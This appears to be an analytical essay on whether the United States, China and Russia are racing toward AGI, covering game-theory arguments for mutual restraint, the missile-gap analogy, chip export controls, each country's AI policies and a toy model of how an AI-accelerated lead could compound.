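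Katzke and Futerman want each country to hold back only if the other does, with inspections to check. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because each country's choice affects the other's. A country that races signals to its rival that it needs to race too, while holding back leaves time for an agreement or for threats to work. But the two authors' case against racing depends on there being a workable alternative. They concede that if countries cannot cooperate and AGI does promise a decisive advantage, racing is one of the few ways left to protect national security.

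Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country that learned how to align AI could share its methods with rivals without needing an agreement, because an accident on either side would threaten both. The United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, for the same reason during the Cold War. Sharing alignment methods would make a careless rival safer, but it would not stop a hostile one from using obedient AI to dominate others.

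A harder problem for these arguments is that they require both governments to believe in the danger. Katzke and Futerman assume that states understand the military value of superintelligence. A government could understand this and also be confident that it could control the technology and contain its rivals' response. It would then prefer racing alone to any other outcome and, as in a prisoner's dilemma, would have reason to race whatever its rival did. If only one government feared losing control, the other could take advantage of its caution.

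Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their model, a mutual pause becomes stable once both states consider losing control of AI bad enough compared with the benefits of winning. They argue that fear of losing control is growing. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same year, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, and 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England. However, the Trump administration's pursuit of dominance shows that one American president's policy is a poor guide to the next president's. Roussel and colleagues also cite polls of the American public, but these are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

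Katzke and Futerman argue that governments should establish a shared understanding of the danger before a race begins. Gruetzemacher and colleagues likewise found that recognising the problem early and building trust over years gave the best chances of a good outcome. That is discouraging if Amodei is right that extremely powerful AI is only a year or two away. Rendall and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, because China does not yet appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

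## The case that there is no single race with a finish line

If China is not trying to build superintelligence first, it is unclear what the United States is racing it toward. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan promises to win the AI race "just like we won the space race". The space race ended when Americans landed on the Moon, but the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that AI has no equivalent moment. In their view, a country that leads this year has to lead again next year, and it could end the contest only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. They want politicians who talk of winning to say openly if they mean any of these.

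Countries can also lead in different areas of AI. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, describes a competition that is splitting into many domains, of which the most advanced models are only one.

Leads are also hard to keep. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. But competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up may cause its rival to speed up too. They admit exceptions, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and craft knowledge. The second exception complicates their argument, since frontier AI runs on the chips those machines make.

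Most sceptics accept that the United States and China compete. They argue that people who profit from the idea of a race have promoted it, that countries gain power by using a technology widely rather than by inventing it first, and that AI will change society over decades.

### Who gains from the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, calls the race for decisive strategic advantage a fiction in his book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026). *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper he wrote with three co-authors, traces how technology companies used the idea to influence policy in Washington. One of the co-authors, Yi-Ling Lu, drew on that work for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

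Her examples go back to 2017, when, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The following year Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Facebook was in trouble over its handling of personal data, warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put America behind China. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

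Politicians heard similar arguments in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) calls this "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies do necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values. People who believe this will tend to see restrictions on those companies as concessions to China.

American companies disagree about what winning means. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". The US government's goal has also changed. Under Biden, it aimed to reach AGI before China. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, said winning would mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Selling chips to China sets back the first goal and may advance the second, so a single race can hardly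 explain both policies.

People who profit from the story may still be right, and Lu accepts that some advocates sincerely believe it. The interests involved are also mixed. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that Lu lists among those who shaped Biden's thinking on AI and China.

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo writes that some researchers first proposed controlling compute to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI. Around 2021 and 2022, in his account, officials and think tanks turned the proposal into a way of slowing China in particular. Triolo also quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the United States and China "can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Amodei now argues that democracies must stay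 ahead.

Another possible explanation for such changes is that China became much better at AI. Ducci and Lee, who study the wider "tech war" between the United States and China, argue that changing narratives in Washington shaped American hostility. They note that prominent realist scholars instead regard this hostility as the inevitable result of China's rise. Narratives could well have affected which policies Washington chose, but it is hard to believe that the United States would have ignored a rival of China's size under any narrative.

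Lu argues that China is not racing, citing its national plan for AI, which concentrates on applications in industry and does not mention AGI. But David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have publicly made the same complaint as DeepSeek's founder, that a shortage of advanced chips is the main limit on their ambitions. China might therefore appear not to be racing because it lacks the chips, even if it wants AGI.

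### How the missile gap fed a real arms race

Lu and Triolo both fear that the story of a race could become self-fulfilling. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how this can happen.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. American intelligence agencies could see little of Soviet territory, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet industry could build. Some estimates allowed for as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

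Several groups in Washington had reasons to believe him. The air force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, produced some of the highest estimates. Democrats accused President Dwight Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, partly because photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown no sign of a large Soviet force, but he could not publish that evidence without revealing the secret flights.

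In September 1961, US intelligence agencies used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union probably had about four operational missiles, and the United States had more.

By then Kennedy had already asked Congress for more missiles, and the build-up continued after the mistake was discovered. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. Khrushchev was now the one behind, and he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to compensate. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet Union expanded its forces until, around 1970, it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that America would not have built such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

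The same process could occur in AI. American officials cannot know what Chinese developers intend, and companies and armed services gain from the most alarming interpretation. The resulting programmes then give China a reason to respond. Triolo writes that officials in Beijing are aware of the American talk of decisive advantage but probably have not thought through what it implies. According to Lu, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that the AI Action Plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

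The false belief in a missile gap made an existing contest bigger and faster, and it persisted after it was disproved. It does not show that a false belief can create a race from nothing, because the Soviet Union really was trying to build intercontinental missiles and would probably have built many more in any case. Pressure from Congress and the armed services also kept the American programme large. AI might be worse in one respect, because satellite photographs could not correct a mistaken estimate as they did in 1961.

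### Is the race real by now?

If belief in a race can produce one, it may already have done so. By 1965 the American missiles were in their silos, so a Soviet planner would have gained nothing from learning that the arms race had begun with an intelligence error. The competition between the United States and China is likewise real, whatever started it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tighter American controls lead a cornered China to seek its own leverage, possibly around Taiwan.

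A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) identifies two "barely controlled" races, one between the superpowers and another between at most a dozen companies. The companies' race is particularly hard for sceptics to dismiss, because OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for customers, investors and researchers if American officials stopped worrying about China. The rivalry with China mainly makes it harder for the government to restrain them.

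How a race began still matters. If each government would prefer mutual restraint but wrongly believes that the other is hurrying toward superintelligence, better information could slow them both. If one of them does want to dominate the other, better information will only confirm the fear. The sceptics have a good case that Washington has overstated China's interest in AGI, but a weaker one that saying so now would be enough to end the competition. Chip controls, retaliation and military programmes have given both governments grounds for suspicion that do not depend on AGI.

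### Power from use rather than invention

A real competition need not reward whoever invents something first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity raise productivity only when thousands of ordinary firms in many industries use them well, which takes decades. He calls this spread through the economy diffusion, and he thinks its importance is missed by the familiar account of how technology makes nations powerful, in which one country dominates an important new industry, collects the profits and pulls ahead. He thinks diffusion depends heavily on having many competent engineers, even if few of them are brilliant.

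In the late nineteenth century, Germany and the United States were both overtaking Britain in industry. Germany looked stronger in the most advanced sciences. Its universities trained the world's best chemists, many Americans went there to study, and by 1914 German companies made the great majority of the world's synthetic dyes. Yet the United States became the leading economic power. By 1913 it produced about a third of the world's manufactured goods, more than Germany and Britain together.

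Machine tools, which cut and shape metal precisely, are a large part of Ding's explanation. British engineers had invented many of the early ones. American gunmakers used such tools to make parts uniform enough to be interchangeable between guns, so workers no longer had to file each piece by hand to fit. Makers of sewing machines, bicycles and later cars took up the same methods.

This spread depended on trained engineers and common standards. An 1862 law gave states land to fund colleges that taught engineering along with agriculture, and these colleges, with other technical institutes, trained mechanical engineers in large numbers. In 1864 William Sellers, a Philadelphia toolmaker, proposed a standard screw thread that an ordinary mechanic could cut more easily than the British one. After the navy and the railways adopted it, bolts from one workshop could fit nuts from another. America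 gained its lead gradually through changes like these, so it is hard to identify a date on which it won.

America also had abundant coal, iron and farmland, and a much larger population than Germany, so one comparison cannot show how much diffusion contributed. Ding's case is stronger because he finds a similar pattern in the first industrial revolution and in the competition between America and Japan over computers and electronics.

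If Ding is right about AI, a country with slightly weaker models could gain more from them than the country that built the best ones. Burrows agrees in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that, for most sectors, the ability to deploy AI at scale matters far more than ever-larger models. China would not necessarily come out ahead, since Ding has argued elsewhere that it is worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at producing them.

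Ding's theory is weaker as an answer to people who want to win the race, because it explains economic leadership over decades and they fear a sudden military advantage. America used atomic bombs in 1945 without waiting for nuclear technology to spread through its economy. Even Germany's lead in chemistry had military value. When the British blockade in the First World War cut off the Chilean nitrate that Germany needed for explosives, a new process for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, in industrial use only since 1913, helped it go on fighting. Germany still lost to a coalition with greater industrial resources, which fits Ding's theory better than the atomic bomb does.

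AI might also change how diffusion works. American industry needed decades to train its engineers. An AI that could do an engineer's job could be copied as soon as it existed, and it could help firms reorganise around it. A country that invented such a system would then have much of the skilled labour that Ding says it needs to put the system to use.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that even very capable AI would spread so quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as important in the way that electricity and the internet are. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and the slower work of adopting those products and reorganising around them. Laboratory progress can be rapid while adoption and reorganisation take decades.

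Factories took a long time to benefit from electricity. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building, which gained them little. The large gains came mostly in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, once firms had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators demand evidence. They infer that governments will have time to adapt, and they recommend making society more resilient to accidents and misuse rather than organising policy around a race to superintelligence.

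High test scores do not refute this view. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and other contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both groups expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon, and agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed in the near future. They disagree about whether this will happen, so the strongest evidence is whether AI takes over whole jobs and changes how organisations work. There is some evidence of this in software engineering. Rendall and colleagues say that AI coding agents now have a crucial role in AI engineering, and suggest that this may be the beginning of an intelligence explosion. However, software is among the easiest fields for AI to enter, because a program can be tested cheaply and needs no new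 factory.

That example also points to the best objection. An AI developer can use its newest system in its own research the day it is ready, and an army can deploy one in secret, without waiting for hospitals and insurers to change their procedures. Earlier technologies also spread slowly partly because people chose to be careful, and a government that believes it is in a race may stop being careful. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the military to integrate AI into a range of systems and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson report that both sides in the war in Ukraine use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

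Slow change would make it much less likely that one country would seize lasting control of the world through a sudden breakthrough. It would do less to prevent people from gradually losing influence as competing firms and armies hand more decisions to AI, because that can happen without anyone reaching a finish line.

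## What the United States, China and Russia are actually doing

The AI race that could matter for centuries is one toward AGI or superintelligence. The best evidence that a country is in that race would be its government accepting drawbacks it would normally avoid, such as higher safety risks or dependence on a foreign supplier, to get there sooner. A large AI budget does not prove that a country is racing, since a government might spend the same money to make its factories more productive, whatever its rivals did.

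### The United States

In January 2025, three days after taking office, Trump signed an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The AI Action Plan followed in July, with more than 90 recommendations. Most are ordinary industrial policy: fewer regulations for developers, faster permits for data centres and power lines, and packages of American chips, models and software for allies to buy. The plan sets no date for AGI and no budget for building it. It recommends research on controlling AI systems and government testing of frontier models for security risks, which suggests that speed is not the only priority.

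Trump's vocabulary can make American aims sound more ambitious than they are. He calls AI "super intelligence", according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026), and his officials have taken up the phrase. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, announced new limits on access to "super intelligence (SI) chips", meaning the kind of chips that already train and run today's models (BIS, 2026). An American official who talks about leading in super intelligence may therefore mean only that American AI should be the best and the most widely used.

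Trump declared on 13 September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", but his view of the danger probably matters more than his slogans. He has rejected Amodei's call for new guardrails and dismissed warnings of an existential threat as "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on leaders preferring mutual restraint, and a president who does not believe that AI could escape human control is unlikely to prefer it.

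In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force and, according to Gizmodo, put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. The choice suggests that he sees AI partly as a security matter, but appointing a coordinator is much less ambitious than the government project to build AGI that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked for. The closest to that is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. It aims to help scientists use AI on government data and supercomputers, not to build AGI.

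American companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI or something beyond it. OpenAI has said so since 2018, and Meta set up a superintelligence laboratory in 2025. They also have the money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft put roughly $400 billion into capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres and their equipment, compared with about $260 billion in 2020 dollars for the entire Apollo programme. The four companies planned to spend well over $600 billion in 2026.

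Little of this spending depends on fear of China. The companies want customers and do not want to fall behind one another, so most would probably be in a hurry even if China had no AI industry. The government contributes mainly by removing obstacles. The race to AGI in the United States is therefore among companies, several of them American.

### Washington's changing chip controls

The American government has gone back and forth on whether to sell AI chips to China. If it were determined to reach AGI before China, it would be unlikely to sell China the chips to build it. The Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April 2025, then reversed that decision in July. By May 2026 it had approved sales of Nvidia's second most powerful chip to ten Chinese companies, although none had yet received any, according to *Trump Wraps China Visit*, a news summary from the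 Council on Foreign Relations.

In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been able to use the best American chips without importing them, by renting time on them in other countries' data centres. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed, if their owner later starts renting them to such customers. Data centres already renting to such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

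The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can do in a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, one of the leading chips of 2023, can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit therefore equals roughly 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports.

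DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a slightly restricted version of the H100. At that rate, 750 chips would take about five months to do the same training. A Chinese company could therefore rent, without a licence, enough computing power to slowly reproduce a two-year-old model, but not enough to train a frontier one.

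The rule's effect will depend on enforcement. Megaspeed of Singapore, the company behind one of the best-known rental arrangements, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that some of Nvidia's most advanced chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. American prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with helping to send restricted chips to Chinese customers. He has pleaded not guilty.

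The same rule made it easier to sell American technology elsewhere. It abolished a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration designed but never enforced, although exporters now need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk of diversion. Washington wants to deny China the most advanced chips and sell them to almost everyone else. This policy is a plausible way to seek dominance in the AI market and may also slow China's progress toward AGI, but a government could adopt it without believing that AGI is close.

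### China's plan to use AI everywhere

China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its more recent policies focus on getting AI widely used. Premier Li Qiang launched the AI Plus initiative in March 2024, and the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for it in August 2025. The council wants more than 70% of the relevant users to have new smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf) by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The policy covers six areas, including science, industry, consumer goods and public administration.

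A country could meet those targets without ever having the world's best model. They resemble what Ding would recommend to a government seeking long-term economic power, which is to spread a good technology as widely as possible. In April 2025, Xi Jinping likewise told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented toward applications.

The Straits Times reports that American companies made many of the biggest advances in humanoid robots, but Chinese companies now lead in putting them to commercial use. China also controls about 80% of several critical parts of the supply chain, including magnets and joints. A country that makes most of the world's robots may gain more from a given AI model than the country that trained it.

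Some Chinese companies have much larger ambitions, similar to OpenAI's. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan for reaching superintelligence in three stages: AI that learns from people, AI that acts with their help, and AI that improves itself until it surpasses them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is AGI.

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese companies do. Alibaba has committed about $53 billion over three years, or nearly $18 billion a year, while the four largest American spenders averaged about $100 billion each in 2025. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. The Stanford figures leave out much of what the Chinese state and China's established companies spend, so the real gap is smaller, but the United States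 probably still spends more.

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and builds new power stations much faster. American AI developers with plenty of chips often have to wait for power, while Chinese developers are more likely to be short of chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had catalogued was in the United States and 15% was in China. Its catalogue covered only a small part of the world's total, and Chinese owners have become more secretive about their machines.

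### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. This fits Anthropic's May 2026 estimate of an American lead of several months or more, and the four months DeepSeek took to respond to OpenAI's o1. Later in 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which almost matched the leading American models, according to The Straits Times.

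These figures compare models that outsiders can test. Developers often use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so the leader may be further ahead than it looks. A seven-month average gap also does not mean that China would reach AGI seven months after the United States. The gap might widen if AI systems began to do most AI research, because the country with more chips could run more of them, or it might almost vanish if progress slowed.

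How the follower keeps up also matters. The US government accuses half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's AI unit, of "industrial scale" distillation, which means training on a rival's outputs. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. A White House official also accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. The Chinese government rejects these accusations, and Moonshot has not responded to the chip allegation.

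If the accusations of distillation are largely true, Chinese companies would be good at catching up but less able to pull ahead, because they would have no better model to copy once they were in front. An American pause would then slow them down too, at least for a time, which weakens the claim that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does. But it would be rash to count on this, because a company can distil American models and still do serious research of its own. DeepSeek has published several original methods that other developers have adopted.

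### Does Beijing want AGI?

Chinese companies could not pursue AGI for long against the wishes of the Communist Party, so their announcements show that its leadership at least tolerates the goal. It is harder to tell whether the leadership shares it.

In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of tasks. The state also backs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 its director, Zhu Songchun, proposed that China treat AGI like the "two bombs, one satellite" programme, which produced the country's nuclear weapons and first satellite. He made the proposal to an advisory body, and there is no public sign that the leadership adopted it.

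Beijing's treatment of American chips is better evidence, because it shows what the government chose when it had to trade speed against another aim. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip that they could legally buy. The government wanted them to use Chinese chips, which were mostly less capable and harder to work with, and so accepted slower progress in the short run to become less dependent on the United States later. A leadership that expected AGI within two years, and wanted it first, would probably have let its companies buy every chip they could get.

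That evidence would be weaker if the government had been holding out for better chips, or was directing the best ones to a secret project. There are some signs of growing concern about frontier AI. China has said it fears that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, could be used against it. In April 2026 a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to the model, and Anthropic refused. The next month the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had begun to keep models closed that they would previously have published, possibly in response to Mythos. If so, American progress has already made Chinese developers more secretive, which is one of the early effects a race would have.

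Beijing also refuses to slow down. Chinese authorities called Amodei's warning about AI "fearmongering" and accused American developers of "malicious competition". Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, paraphrases the Chinese position as saying that Americans should slow down their own systems if they are frightened of them. AI that improves itself without human direction does not yet seem imminent in China, so officials there can regard the danger as an American one.

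This is a poor reason for confidence if Chinese models are only seven months behind. But a government can refuse to slow down without deciding to speed up, and Beijing restricts AI in ways that a government concerned only with speed would avoid. Rapley, who describes America as running sprints and China as running a marathon, notes that Beijing has pressed employers to slow job losses and is building a formal system for regulating AI. In March 2026 it also restricted the use of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, in government agencies and state-owned companies because of security concerns.

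On the public evidence, it is more likely than not that China's leaders are not running a programme to reach AGI before the United States. They want AI throughout their economy, independence from American suppliers and models that are close to the best. But if they achieved these aims, they could quickly start racing. China would already have the engineers, the power stations and several companies that want to build superintelligence, and would mainly need more chips.

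### Russia's smaller ambitions

Putin made his best-known remark about AI to students on 1 September 2017: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," in the version given by *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). He went on to say that nobody should have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge with the world if it became the leader. Although people often quote the remark as a declaration of Russian ambition, he was already at least as worried that another country would succeed as he was hopeful that Russia would.

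On 26 November 2026, Putin took the remark back at AI Journey, an annual conference held by the state-controlled bank Sber. He said that much had changed and that owning the newest AI was no longer enough to put a country ahead in technology (Pravda.ru, 2026). To lead, he argued, a country also had to get people and autonomous systems to work well together, and to reorganise its management, industry, economy and social services around that. The Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ carried the same statement in *Путин рассказал, что необходимо для технологического превосходства* (2026).

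This view is respectable and close to Ding's, but it also suits Putin, because Russia has no chance of building the best models. He told the same conference that the most advanced models are increasingly expensive, need giant computing centres and may never make enough money to repay the banks that finance them, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). Investors in the United States have similar doubts.

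Putin's main aim is what he calls sovereign AI, meaning models that Russians train and control. He says foreign suppliers can cut Russia off, as many Western technology companies did after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and he does not want a repeat in which "someone presses a button and everything stops working". He also fears that a model trained on foreign values would quietly pass them on to millions of Russians. He was already warning against a Western AI monopoly in 2023 (Reuters, *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly*, 2023).

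The government has announced several measures to bring this about. In November 2025 Putin called for a national task force on Russian models (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*). In April 2026 he announced a commission to coordinate AI strategy, and a law to support AI development took effect in July. He now proposes to update the national strategy, which Sputnik describes as running to 2036, and to build large and small nuclear plants to power data centres. He also wants phones and other devices to come with Russian AI applications preinstalled.

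Russia has its own models, including Sber's GigaChat and Alice, made by the technology company Yandex. But ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot*, a report by Czech public television, says both companies used Western and Chinese models to train them. Russian models are furthest behind in general knowledge, handling very long texts and difficult programming. Even Rosneft, an oil company with close ties to the Kremlin, objected in 2025 that training models entirely within Russia was not technically feasible, because the country lacked the computing infrastructure and enough suitable data in Russian.

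Money alone would not solve these problems. Sanctions make American chips scarce and expensive, and the new American rule on remote access covers Russia as well as China. Many technology workers left Russia after it invaded Ukraine, and the war takes money that might have gone into data centres. Ukrainian drones have attacked several of Moscow's most powerful data centres this year, according to Mint, citing The New York Times.

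Many Russian companies have therefore turned to open-weight Chinese models, mainly Qwen and DeepSeek, which they run on their own servers. China cannot switch off a copy that already runs on a Russian server, so this gives Putin some of the independence he wants. It does less to address his worry about values, because China requires AI services to respect "core socialist values", and a Chinese model that a Russian company downloads may reflect some of those values.

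Russia shows some restraint, though little of it concerns loss of control. In one speech, Putin said he wanted the law to list actions that AI agents may not take without human supervision, and insurance to cover the agents' mistakes. He also warned against excessive prohibitions and said that blocking the technology was impossible.

### Why a country far from the frontier still matters

Russia cannot win a race to AGI, but it can affect one. It has about as many nuclear warheads as the United States, so a country seeking dominance through AI would have to overcome Russia's deterrent too. If Russia believed it was losing that deterrent, it could interfere with the leading country's AI programme without having a frontier model of its own.

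Russia can also use any model that a Chinese or American company publishes, on the day it comes out, and a slightly older model may be good enough for surveillance, propaganda or drones. If the United States and China agreed to slow down, Russia could not quickly overtake them, but it could give researchers and companies a place to work outside the agreement. It has few chips to offer them now, though that could change over a decade.

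Most countries are in a position closer to Russia's than to America's or China's. Nearly every government will have to rely on AI and chips developed elsewhere. Fear of that dependence leads governments to buy data centres and train national models even when they have no hope of leading. This spending is mostly insurance, though it can look like a race to AGI.

### The three countries compared

| | United States | China | Russia |
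|---|---|---|---|
| Main stated aim | Dominance in AI, with the world using American technology | AI throughout the economy, and world leadership in AI by 2030 | Its own models, and wide use at home |
| Who builds the models | Private companies | Mostly private companies, under party supervision | Mainly Sber and Yandex |
| Position | At the frontier | About seven months behind on average since 2023 | Far behind, and reliant on foreign models |
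| Main shortage | Electricity | Advanced chips | Chips, skilled people and money |
| Signs of hurry | Record spending, few regulations, tighter chip controls | Alleged smuggling and distillation, refusal to slow down | Repeated new strategies, nuclear power for data centres |
| Signs of restraint | Some developers have promised to slow down | Limits on AI agents and job losses, preference for Chinese chips over faster ones | Planned limits on AI agents |
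| Trying to reach AGI first? | Leading companies are, but the government has no public programme of its own | Some companies are, but the leadership probably is not | No |

The United States and China compete hard over AI, and each does some things because it fears the other, but they are not yet clearly competing for the same thing. American companies want AGI, the White House wants American technology to dominate, and Beijing wants to use AI in its factories and to stop relying on American suppliers.

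Several developments would show that the American and Chinese governments had begun a true race to AGI. In China, the clearest sign would be an order for rival companies to pool their chips in a single project, especially if it diverted chips from the factories and consumer services that AI Plus is supposed to transform. Other signs would be a decision to buy as many Nvidia chips as possible, despite the policy of self-reliance, and tight secrecy around the best researchers. There are already hints of such secrecy. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to travel to the United States.

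In the United States, the equivalent would be the government paying for a company's largest training run, taking control of it or overriding safety objections to finish it before China. Chip controls are weaker evidence, because a government might want them for purely military or commercial reasons. Timing would also help distinguish a race from two countries that are each enthusiastic about AI for their own reasons. If Beijing started a crash programme within months of an American one, the most likely explanation would be fear of the rival. If American developers slowed down and Chinese developers kept the same pace, that would suggest China had its own reasons for building AI.

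## Whether a lead in AI could become lasting dominance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). A country can be the strongest in the world without having such an advantage. In 1946 the United States had the largest economy and the only atomic bombs, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe.

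Bostrom thought the result of a race would depend on how the leader's head start compared with the time AI took to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that change took decades, a rival one year behind would go through most of it alongside the leader. If it took a week, the same rival would still be working towards human-level AI when the leader reached superintelligence.

### How a short lead could become a large one

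Suppose that AI capability doubles every four months and that the follower is four months behind, so the leader's AI is twice as capable. Now suppose the leader's systems become good enough to take over its AI research, and its progress becomes ten times faster, with a doubling every twelve days. The follower continues at the old pace until it reaches the same stage four months later. By then the leader has gone through ten more doublings, so its AI is about 1,000 times as capable as the follower's. If the follower then speeds up to the same pace, the leader keeps this 1,000-fold advantage, even though the follower is still only four months behind.

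The result depends above all on how long the follower takes to speed up:

| When the follower reaches the faster pace | Leader's advantage from then on |
|---|---|
| At the same moment as the leader | 2 times |
| One month later | About 10 times |
| Two months later | About 45 times |
| Four months later | About 1,000 times |
| Eight months later | About 500,000 times |

The pace would probably rise gradually rather than all at once. If it rose to ten times its old level over 18 months, and the follower's pace rose in the same way four months later, the leader would be tens or hundreds of times ahead when it reached full speed. The figure would depend on the shape of the rise. A gradual start would therefore reduce the leader's advantage but not remove it.

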